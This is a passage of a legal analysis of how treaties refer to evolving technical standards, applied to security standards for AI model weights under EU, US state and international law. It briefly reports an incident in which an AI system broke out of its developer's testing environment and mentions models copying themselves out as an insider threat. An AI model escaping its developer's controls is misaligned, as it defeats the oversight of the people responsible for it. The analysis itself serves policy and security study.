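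Free access also creates a funding problem. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, points out that European standards organisations rely on sales to fund their work. If sales fall, governments or participating companies will have to replace the money, and companies that pay for a standard may expect more influence over it. ISO and the IEC also have an interest because many harmonised standards reproduce their texts. In December 2024, they sued the Commission over its decision to release some of these standards.

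Outside the EU, no general rule requires a standard with legal effects to be free to read. The WTO's Code of Good Practice lets standards bodies charge for their texts, as long as foreign buyers pay the same price as domestic ones apart from delivery costs. A treaty could therefore oblige states to apply an ISO security standard that their citizens would have to buy to read, unless the drafters negotiated free access with ISO.

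## What happens when a standard changes after a state has agreed to it?

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to make data centres follow a published security standard. Two years later, researchers break one of the encryption methods that the standard allows, and the standards body issues a second version without it. If the treaty refers only to the first version, attackers can exploit a known weakness while governments negotiate an amendment. If it refers to whatever version is current, each party now has to enforce a text that did not exist when it signed. Drafters can choose either outcome or something in between. If they don't specify which version applies, a court may have to decide.

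### Drafting the reference

The table shows how different wording would treat the second version.

| Wording | When version 2 binds a state | What the state has consented to |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 1 of the standard" | When a treaty amendment takes effect for it | The exact text |
| "The standard, as amended" | As soon as the standards body adopts it | Whatever that body writes later |
| "The standard, as amended and accepted by the parties" | Once the parties accept it | Each new text |
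| "The standard, as amended, unless a party objects within 12 months" | After the deadline, if the state has not objected | Each new text, possibly by silence |
| "The standard, as amended, from two years after each amendment" | After the transition period | Whatever that body writes later, with time to prepare |

Naming a specific version of a standard in a treaty gives a parliament the most control, but it may oblige a state to keep using a method that is no longer safe. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring measures "no less effective than" the named version, as some UNCLOS articles do with external rules. A state could then adopt a newer version on its own, but could not require other states to do the same.

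Referring to a standard "as amended" updates a treaty obligation fastest, but it also requires states to place the most trust in the standards body. The body might extend an encryption standard to cover staff vetting, which would expand the treaty obligation too. A careful drafter would therefore name the body and limit the subjects on which its changes apply under the treaty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the outside rules need to be precise as well as adaptable. Precision also helps governments decide whether to consent, because they can estimate the cost of future encryption rules more easily than the cost of a future policy on "responsible security".

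Requiring the parties to accept each update works well in a nuclear supply agreement, where two governments can exchange letters. In a treaty with a hundred parties, the requirement is ambiguous. If all of them must accept, one government can block every update. If each state's acceptance binds only that state, the parties will end up following different versions of the standard.

When a treaty treats silence as acceptance, as under the IMO's tacit acceptance procedure, governments can't hold up a change by failing to respond. They can still object, however, and the state that objects may be the one whose conduct matters most. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially.

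Drafters can add a transition period to any of the dynamic clauses. The International Law Commission (2018) gives an example from the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with states outside it. In 2003 the parties decided to treat a state as an outsider for one group of gases unless it had accepted two later amendments. A state that needed more time could keep its status until the parties' 2005 meeting if it declared that it intended to ratify and showed that it already met the earlier controls. Developing countries had until 2016. Delay is more dangerous for a security standard, because attackers can learn the old version's flaws from the new one. A treaty could allow a few weeks for urgent software fixes and a year or more for changes to buildings.

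### When the treaty does not say

Some treaties refer to a standard without giving a version, or require "adequate" protection without naming a standard. A court then has to work out whether the parties meant the duty's content to change.

The leading judgment is *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), in which the International Court of Justice decided whether Costa Rica could carry paying tourists on the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river's waters and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 commerce meant trade in goods, so the right did not cover passengers. The court disagreed. It presumes, as a general rule, that parties who use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, knowing that its meaning is likely to evolve, intended it to evolve. On this reasoning,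 a court that applies the modern meaning respects the parties' original intention. "Commerce" was a generic term and the treaty had no end date, so Costa Rica could carry the tourists.

The commentary *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) notes that lawyers had mainly associated this kind of interpretation with human rights treaties. The 2009 judgment made clear that it is also part of general international law.

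The presumption does not apply to every term. In a 1999 case between Botswana and Namibia, the International Court of Justice used the original meaning of "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 treaty. The International Law Commission observes that judgments favouring the original meaning mostly concern specific terms, such as this one or the "mouth" of a river, while those favouring an evolving meaning tend to concern more general terms.

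An arbitral tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration had gone further in its 2005 *Iron Rhine* award. An 1839 treaty let Belgium extend a road or canal across Dutch territory to Germany at its own expense, and the route was eventually built as the Iron Rhine railway. Regular traffic stopped in 1991, and Belgium later wanted to reopen the line for much heavier freight. The dispute was about technical developments, such as electrification, that nobody could have foreseen in 1839, rather than the meaning of a generic word. The tribunal still preferred an evolving interpretation because it kept the treaty effective for its purpose, a lasting commercial link, and held that the 1839 article covered the modernisation.

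However, Belgium did not automatically have to pay for everything. The Netherlands had to restore the line to its 1991 condition at its own expense. In deciding who should pay for upgrading it, the arbitrators would consider what was reasonable and the balance the treaty had struck. A state that has to meet a newer, more expensive standard could use this reasoning to argue about who pays.

Under these rulings, a duty to keep data "adequately" secure would very probably evolve, and a reference to "Version 1" would not. The answer is less clear when a treaty gives only a standard's title. The title is a specific term, which suggests the text as it stood at signing, but the *Iron Rhine* reasoning favours the current text if the old one no longer protects anything. A court might also hesitate to apply the current text because the meaning of "commerce" changed gradually with general usage, whereas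 a new version of a standard comes from a particular body on a particular day. Applying the new version would require the further inference that the parties meant to adopt whatever that body decided.

### Later agreement and practice

The parties can also settle a treaty's meaning themselves after signing. Harrison finds that in the law of the sea, states have preferred flexible, pragmatic methods to formal amendment. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives such methods legal effect. Under paragraph (a), an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application. Paragraph (b) adds later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning.

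The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) includes the International Law Commission's conclusions in its annex. A later agreement on how to interpret a treaty need not be legally binding, and a decision at a conference of the treaty's parties can contain one. In 1991, for example, a conference of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention specified that the treaty's ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. Parties to a security treaty could similarly declare that its reference to a standard means the latest version.

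A decision's effect depends on whether the parties agree in substance, and adopting it by consensus does not prove that they do. Consensus normally means only that nobody formally objected. The International Law Commission recounts a 2002 meeting on biodiversity at which the chair declared guidelines on invasive species adopted even though Australia maintained a formal objection. The UN's Legal Counsel later advised that a state can join a consensus while rejecting parts of the text. Some decisions only offer governments practical options. For example, the parties to the tobacco control treaty listed ways to pay for testing cigarettes.

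As with custom, companies' conduct does not itself count as practice, and a state's silence may count as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction. The WTO Appellate Body has said silence can count as acceptance when a state learns of other parties' practice in a forum where members discuss it.

The parties can also go only so far by reinterpreting a treaty. An early draft of the Vienna Convention would have let them modify a treaty through practice, but governments voted in 1968 to delete that article, by 53 votes to 15 with 26 abstentions. The 2018 conclusions presume that parties acting in this way intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it, and note that states have not generally recognised a power to amend by practice. The International Law Commission found that the ICJ prefers reading words broadly to holding that practice has changed a treaty. A conference decision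 that updated a reference with no version number would therefore probably count as interpretation. Replacing "Version 1" with "Version 2" would contradict the text, so a formal amendment would be safer.

### Guidelines and the whaling dispute

The 1946 whaling convention puts its catch limits in a schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. An amendment does not bind a party that objects. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan objected in time to the 1982 moratorium but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began whaling under an article that allows permits "for purposes of scientific research". A second programme, launched in 2005, set annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

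Australia sued in 2010, arguing that governments could permit the killing of whales for research only when non-lethal methods were unavailable. It relied partly on the commission's resolutions and guidelines, which it presented as later agreement and practice under Article 31(3).

The International Court of Justice held that Australia and the intervening state, New Zealand, overstated the legal significance of these texts. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not count as a later agreement on the article's meaning or as practice establishing one. The opposite ruling would have made the right to object almost worthless, because a majority could have used a resolution to impose a change that a party had refused to accept as an amendment.

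The International Court of Justice gave more weight to texts adopted by consensus, accepting that they may be relevant to interpreting the convention even though they are not binding. But the texts in this case contained only a request that governments consider whether non-lethal methods would be enough. The court did not interpret this as a ban on lethal methods wherever an alternative existed.

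Even so, the guidelines helped Australia win its case at the International Court of Justice. The court held that because the parties have a duty to cooperate with the commission, they should give "due regard" to recommendations to assess non-lethal alternatives. Japan accepted that it had to give the recommendations due consideration. The court therefore expected Japan's research plan to include some analysis of those alternatives, but it found no evidence that Japan had studied them. Japan's stated policy of killing no more whales than necessary, and expert evidence of progress in non-lethal techniques, also counted against it. The failure to study alternatives was one of several flaws that led the court to hold that the permits were not for scientific research and to order Japan to revoke them.

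A government that has joined a consensus on security guidelines may be free to depart from them, but it should keep a record showing that it considered them. The reason for keeping such a record is weaker under a treaty that creates no body for the parties to cooperate with, because the duty of due regard in this case came from the duty to cooperate.

### Who gets to write the rules?

A parliament that approves a treaty with a dynamic reference may never vote on the rules that later bind the country. Officials and engineers write those rules, often in meetings that few legislators follow. Informal reinterpretation of a treaty raises the same concern. The International Law Commission notes that some governments at the Vienna conference feared that allowing practice to modify treaties would cause constitutional difficulties at home, and it considers this concern more relevant now.

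It cites, among other cases, a 2001 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on NATO's new strategic concept, which included operations beyond the defence of member states. A parliamentary group argued that the concept changed the NATO treaty and needed parliament's approval. The judges rejected the claim but held that the government may not develop a treaty beyond the limits of what parliament approved.

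Poorer states also complain that they may have to buy equipment to meet standards they had almost no part in writing. Standards bodies work through many specialised committees, and a small government may have one official to cover several of them, while rich countries and large companies can send specialists. Most states have no seat on the ICAO Council at any given time. The IMO's tonnage test is a partial exception, since it gives considerable influence to Liberia, a poor country with a huge ship register.

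Sohn's reply that a state consents in advance when it joins the treaty is reasonable but incomplete. Parliaments also leave technical details, such as the choice of encryption methods, to domestic regulators. But a parliament can take that power back by passing a law, whereas a state can take power back from an international body only by persuading the other parties or leaving the treaty. The argument from advance consent is therefore most convincing when the treaty limits what the body may change, a condition close to the one the German judges set.

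States can also object, notify a difference or withdraw. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Leaving was fairly easy for Japan because it did not need other countries' permission to hunt there. A poor state whose exports depend on foreign ports has the same legal right to opt out of a shipping rule, but much less practical freedom to do so. If nobody in the ministry has read an amendment before the deadline for objecting, the state's silence is poor evidence that it consented.

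A state's right to take part in writing the rules answers the objection only if the state can use it. The UN's food and health agencies set up a trust fund in 2003 that paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend meetings of Codex, the food standards body. Such funds help, but a delegate also needs technical support at home to challenge a draft. Attending without that support carries a small legal risk, because others may later argue that a state accepted a practice if it heard about it and didn't object.

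These replies justify letting experts update the means of meeting a duty, such as replacing a broken encryption method, but not enlarge the duty itself, and only if every party can comment and has a realistic chance to object. In the dispute over the IMO's net-zero framework, governments disagreed about whether the amendment would update the means or enlarge the duty, and a drafting formula cannot settle that kind of disagreement in advance.

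## Which AI security standards exist, and which laws refer to them?

As of the end of 2026, no treaty refers to a technical standard for protecting model weights. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States address security, but none requires developers to meet a named standard. This is partly because the most detailed text on protecting weights is a first draft, and most of the finished standards cover ordinary information security.

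Ordinary security standards suit organisations that hold data such as customer records, and they let each organisation decide which attackers to worry about. Model weights are harder to protect, because a foreign intelligence service may be willing to spend years trying to steal them. The developer can't lock them away either, since its chips need them whenever the model runs.

### RAND's five levels and the SL5 draft

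Most work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The report then defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop:

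- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic attempts
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** most operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies
- **SL5:** those agencies' top-priority operations

RAND suggested preliminary security measures for each level, but it has no power to require them. Its scale is mainly useful because it lets governments and companies use terms like "SL3" to mean roughly the same thing.

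Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the top level into draft requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the contributors do not necessarily endorse the text. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

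Under the draft, machines that handle protected weights sit in a "weight enclave" inside a network with no outside connections. The enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights out even if other defences fail, so large transfers require encrypted storage devices. Staff need the highest of five clearance levels to enter the protected area unescorted. The building must follow parts of the specification for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence.

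The drafters do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance network links can withstand a state attacker. If the links can't, training one model across several sites may be impractical. Current commercial hardware also lacks some of the required chip protections.

Version 0.1 covers mainly measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A government that made this version compulsory would impose an incomplete design.

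The draft is an overlay, meaning a list of additions and changes to a catalogue of security measures, which the US government publishes. It also relies on US specifications for encryption and construction. A treaty that referred to the draft would therefore refer indirectly to texts that American agencies can rewrite.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends RAND's approach to the know-how behind models. It identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge, some as simple as a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and proposes five more security levels. RAND calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a lawyer trying to turn it into a duty would first have to decide which level a developer should reach.

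### Developers' own commitments

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which usually include security commitments. These are company policies, but they deal directly with theft of model weights, and some are fairly clear about which attackers they cover.

Anthropic's framework, for example, includes a security standard called ASL-3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its aim, which is for the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover a state that develops a new attack specifically for Anthropic, and the company expected to need a higher standard for such attackers later. The review criticised the framework for giving no measurable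 threshold that security must meet.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended security roughly matching levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. A company can adopt RAND's levels without being legally required to, and can revise its framework later.

### NIST and its AI centre

The SL5 draft builds on SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy measures for organisations, from passwords to door locks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the catalogue and is writing its own overlays to adapt it to AI.

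NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists model weights among the components that the overlays will address. (The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) One of the five planned overlays is for AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer overlay would link the SP 800-53 catalogue to two earlier NIST texts, one on secure software development for AI models and the other a draft on managing misuse that includes advice on preventing model theft.

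Progress has been slow. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST hoped to issue its AI security guidance that summer. When NIST updated the overlay project's page on 20 October, it still offered only a 2025 concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate-impact security baseline. That baseline is for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, so an overlay for frontier AI developers would probably need a higher starting point.

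NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the misuse draft, also tests models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release to see whether their abilities create cybersecurity risks. Such tests can show how dangerous a stolen model would be, but not how well its developer protects it.

### ISO, ETSI and Chinese standards

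The best-known information security standard is ISO/IEC 27001 (current edition 2022). It governs how an organisation manages information security (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). A company assesses its own risks, chooses measures to address them, and can hire an outside auditor to certify the result. It could therefore be certified without having planned for an attack by a foreign intelligence service. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes a similar approach to managing AI more generally.

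ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, has written a standard specifically on AI cyber security. The text is based on a British government code of practice. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and later made it a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. They include proportionate protection for confidential model weights, but they are a baseline for AI systems of every kind, including simple chatbots, and do not set a level of protection against attacks by states.

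China's main standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory. It deals largely with training data and the content a model may generate for the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that is also non-binding, lists theft of a model's parameters as a risk of AI. However, China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a graded protection scheme, which national standards set out in detail. This gives ordinary information security standards more legal force in China than in most countries, though the scheme was designed for computer networks in general.

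| Text | Author and date | Written for theft of weights? | Level of detail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five security levels | RAND, 2024 | Yes | Moderate; preliminary measures for each level | Research report |
| SL5 Standard | SL5 Task Force, March 2026 | Yes, by states | High, but incomplete | Draft version 0.1 |
| Company frameworks | Individual developers, revised often | Partly | Mostly general | Company policy |
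| AI developer overlay | NIST, in preparation | Partly | Not yet settled | Planned |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC, 2022 | No | General process and a list of measures | Published; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, 2023 | No | General process | Published; voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, 2025 | Only in part | Baseline principles | Published; voluntary |
| GB/T 45654 | Chinese standards authorities, 2025 | No | Detailed on data and content | Published; recommended |

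None of the standards written mainly to prevent theft of AI model weights comes from a body like ISO, which is open to standards institutes from every country. Trade law's duty to use international standards is therefore unlikely to cover these texts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest security duty of the laws considered here. Article 55 applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Paragraph 1(d), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

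"Ensure" is a demanding verb, but "adequate" doesn't specify the level of protection required. The recitals, which explain an EU law without creating duties, clarify this somewhat. The European Commission's *Recital 115* explicitly mentions model theft and suggests that securing weights, algorithms and servers could help. A company that protected its weights badly would therefore struggle to argue that the article doesn't cover them.

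A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Its main promise, as reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial copy, *Code of Practice* (2025), is that signatories will protect their models so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. The promise lasts until the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

The measures are more concrete than the promise. As ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains, a signatory has to:

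- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices it does not manage
- protect weights in storage and in transit
- limit physical access to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people or devices

The company defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers these measures are meant to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate measures depend on this goal. The third draft of the code, in March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, which would have put a private research institute's scale into the EU's main guidance on the law. The final version gives the company more discretion, but the company must still consider insiders and non-state outside attackers.

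The code contains one provision that could become more demanding without being amended. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that suitable measures will often require "at least the state of the art", which a better security standard could raise. The phrase does not refer to a particular standard, however, so a regulator would have to show what the state of the art was.

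The code's security commitment also has a sizeable exemption for models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the exemption also means the commitment can stop covering a model because someone else publishes the weights of a better one.

Under Article 55(2), companies "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is published. Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers. Signing the code provides less certainty because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than the models covered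 by Article 55.

A developer can therefore meet its EU duty without following any named standard, but it must persuade the Commission that its protection is adequate. The code gives them a starting point for that discussion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety and security chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

### California and Illinois

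In the United States, the laws in force come from states such as California, which are not states under international law. Most of the security provisions in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It must also cover the company's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or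 transfer.

The law requires a company only to *describe* its approach to outside standards, so it need not adopt any particular one. But the company must *comply with* the framework it writes. If it promises to meet RAND's SL3, California can enforce that promise, even though no legislature chose SL3. The company may still change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

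This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that commits to SL4 and narrowly misses it has broken the law, but it probably would not have if it had committed only to "reasonable safeguards". The requirement to publish gives companies some reason to promise more, because customers and competitors can see a weak promise. But the law lets companies black out details to protect their security, and outsiders may have trouble judging what is left.

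Reporting duties are weaker still for theft. The theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm can count under a separate heading, but only once a catastrophic risk has materialised. If a foreign agency copied a company's best model and used it secretly for a year, the company might never have to report the theft to California.

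Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It repeats California's wording on standards and weights, but the duty to have a framework starts only in January 2028. From then on, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so the law holds auditors to an outside standard but does not hold developers to one in protecting their weights.

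TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that Illinois would require compliance judgments "without established national standards", as the Daily Herald reported. The complaint is partly justified, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework but has no agreed benchmark for judging whether that framework is good enough. Removing the audit would not create a benchmark, though, and yearly audits may help one develop.

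Both laws can also give federal guidance the force of law for a company that chooses to follow it. The state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer may declare that it will follow that text instead. Any failure to meet the designated text then "shall constitute a violation" of the state law. California allows this only for its incident reporting rules, while Illinois allows it for the whole act. In both states, the federal text must contain rules on incident reporting, and in Illinois it must also require independent audits, so a NIST overlay that only listed security measures would not qualify.

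New York has its own law on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. That is true of the paperwork the laws require, but they do not set a common level of security.

### Bills in Congress and government purchasing

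Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act has the strongest requirement, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could perhaps make good security a condition of approval, but this might come too late, because a thief can copy the weights while the developer is still testing the model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle see security problems earlier. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

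Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and a rival bill on the same day, 23 July, and both groups pointed to the same incident, in which an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment (MINT Lab, 2026). Lawmakers were thus reacting to a model's escape rather than to theft, though the defences against the two overlap a good deal. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

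Government purchasing may give a standard force sooner than any of these bills. The 2026 defence budget law ordered the Pentagon to create and implement a security assessment framework for the AI it buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. Wasi and colleagues describe a precedent in software, where a US executive order and purchasing rules made lists of a program's components a de facto requirement without a treaty. A developer that does not sell to the government could ignore such a framework, just as a country that builds its own reactors can ignore a nuclear supplier's conditions.

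RAND has outlined a similar programme, in which the government would authorise developers for federal use. It also describes three other models: compulsory standards for high-risk developers, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help.

### How strong are the verbs?

The table ranks the provisions now on the books in the EU, California and Illinois, from the strongest duty to the weakest.

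| Provision | Operative words | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Must reach a level of protection that the law does not define |
| California and Illinois: the framework | "write, implement, comply with" | Must keep the promises it wrote for itself |
| California and Illinois: designated federal texts | "shall constitute a violation" | Must meet the federal text, if it chose to rely on it |
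| EU AI Act, Article 55(2): harmonised standards | "grants providers the presumption of conformity" | Gains legal certainty by following the standard |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(2): codes of practice | "may rely on" | May use the code as evidence of compliance |
| California and Illinois: outside standards | "describes how" it approaches "incorporating" them | Must explain its approach |

The most strongly worded obligation refers to no outside standard, and the provision that mentions national and international standards most directly requires only a description. Legislators could change this quickly if a suitable standard existed, since Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act already provides for one.

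### Treaties

The most relevant treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day, but signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the convention. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members.

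The convention does not refer to any security standard. Article 12 comes closest. It requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems, and says these measures "could include" requirements on adequate quality and security. This wording is weaker than "take into account" in the law of the sea, because a party need not even consider a particular text. The explanatory report says that standards and technical specifications can help people judge whether a system is trustworthy, but names none for model weights.

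Even if Article 12 were stricter, the convention's scope would make it a poor basis for a security duty. The convention generally does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most valuable weights are often those it has not released. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and governments usually treat the theft of such weights as a national security matter.

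The 2001 Budapest Convention and the newer UN convention on cybercrime require states to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it, but neither refers to a standard for protecting model weights.

Some non-binding instruments mention model weights. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers recommends securing them, in language much like the EU's later recital. At the May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. Neither text names a technical standard, and the Seoul promises do not count as state practice because companies made them.

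## How could an AI security standard become binding on states?

No court has decided whether a state broke international law by letting someone steal an AI model, and no treaty contains a standard that a court could apply to the question. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the legal routes by which such a standard could become binding.

State A hosts a frontier AI developer. A standards body has published version 1 of a security standard for model weights, and A's law requires developers to follow it. One January, researchers break an encryption method that version 1 allows, and the body issues version 2, which no longer allows it. A's regulator reads version 2, hears from the developer that switching will be expensive, and postpones a decision until the next scheduled review of the law. In March of the following year, a criminal gang exploits the broken method and copies the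 developer's best model. The developer had complied fully with version 1. The gang runs the model on rented servers in a third country and uses it to shut down hospitals in State B.

### Three treaty clauses

Suppose that A and B have both joined a treaty that refers to the standard "as amended". A's obligation then depends on the verb the treaty uses. If the treaty had instead named version 1, A would have fully met its obligation.

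If A only has to "take into account" the standard when it regulates developers, A is probably not in breach. ITLOS read these words in 2024 as requiring due consideration in good faith, and A's regulator met that requirement for version 2 if its file shows that it honestly compared the cost with the risk. A file containing only the developer's complaint would be harder to defend. Any argument that A had no duty to reconsider because it passed its law before version 2 existed should fail, since "as amended" would be nearly pointless if the duty to consider the standard ended on the day the law passed.

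Under a duty to "adopt laws with at least the same effect as" the standard, A has been in breach since before the theft. A court would compare A's law with version 2, so B would not need to prove the theft. A could escape if another of its laws had the same effect, for example by banning the broken method generally. It could also argue that it needed more time. Read literally, the clause puts every party in breach on the day version 2 comes out. A court would probably allow a reasonable time to legislate, but fourteen months is a long time for removing one encryption method.

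The answer might have been different if the drafters had copied Article 211(2) of UNCLOS and written "generally accepted" standards. Version 2 would then not have counted as generally accepted until enough states had adopted it. That wording protects states from obscure standards, but here it would have excused A for keeping a broken one.

The widest duty is to "ensure compliance with" the standard. In its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, ITLOS read a similar duty as one of due diligence, so neither a theft nor a lapse by the developer would by itself put A in breach. But A is in breach here too, because it can't have done enough to make its developer comply with version 2 while its own law required version 1. To avoid the breach, A would have had to inspect the developer as well as change the law.

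With different facts, the three clauses come apart in other ways:

| What A did about version 2 | "Take into account" | "At least the same effect as" | "Ensure compliance with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked at it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Studied it and decided to wait | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| Made it law but never inspected | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Made it law, inspected properly, and thieves still got in | No breach | No breach | No breach |

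If B proved a breach, A would have to bring its law up to date, but B would get compensation only if it also showed that the breach caused its loss. When the International Court of Justice found in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, it awarded no compensation, because nobody could show with enough certainty that proper efforts would have stopped the killing. B is better placed, since the gang used the method that version 2 removed. If the gang had bribed an employee instead, version 2 might have made no difference. A would also argue that the gang could have done the same damage with a model anyone can download.

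### The same theft with no treaty

Without a treaty, State B has to rely on customary law, and its argument would start with the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait closely, must have known about the minefield, and warned nobody. The judges relied on the rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states.

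The judgment also makes B's case easier to prove. Control over territory does not by itself show that a state knew what was happening there. But a victim state usually can't investigate on another state's soil, so the judges let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

B would next argue that A could foresee the harm. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice tied the duty to prevent environmental harm to how foreseeable and how severe the harm would be. In 2024, RAND described dozens of ways to attack a developer, and developers plan for theft in their own policies. A had even passed a law on the subject. The regulator's file, which protected A under the "take into account" wording, now shows that A had known about the flaw for more than a year.

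Finally, B would use version 2 to measure A's conduct, since the court accepted in 2025 that current standards can include recommended technical norms. B would argue that a careful government would have made its developer change the lock once it was told that the lock was broken and that a replacement existed. B wouldn't need to claim that version 2 was binding.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. It argues that a state's obligation to protect life applies whatever form a threat takes, so it covers AI as it covers natural disasters. It adds that the obligation extends to threats that start in one state and appear in another, citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has been less willing to go that far. In 2024 it refused to hear a claim by young people in Portugal against 32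 other countries over their emissions, because the claimants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. A court could reject a claim by B's hospital patients for the same reason.

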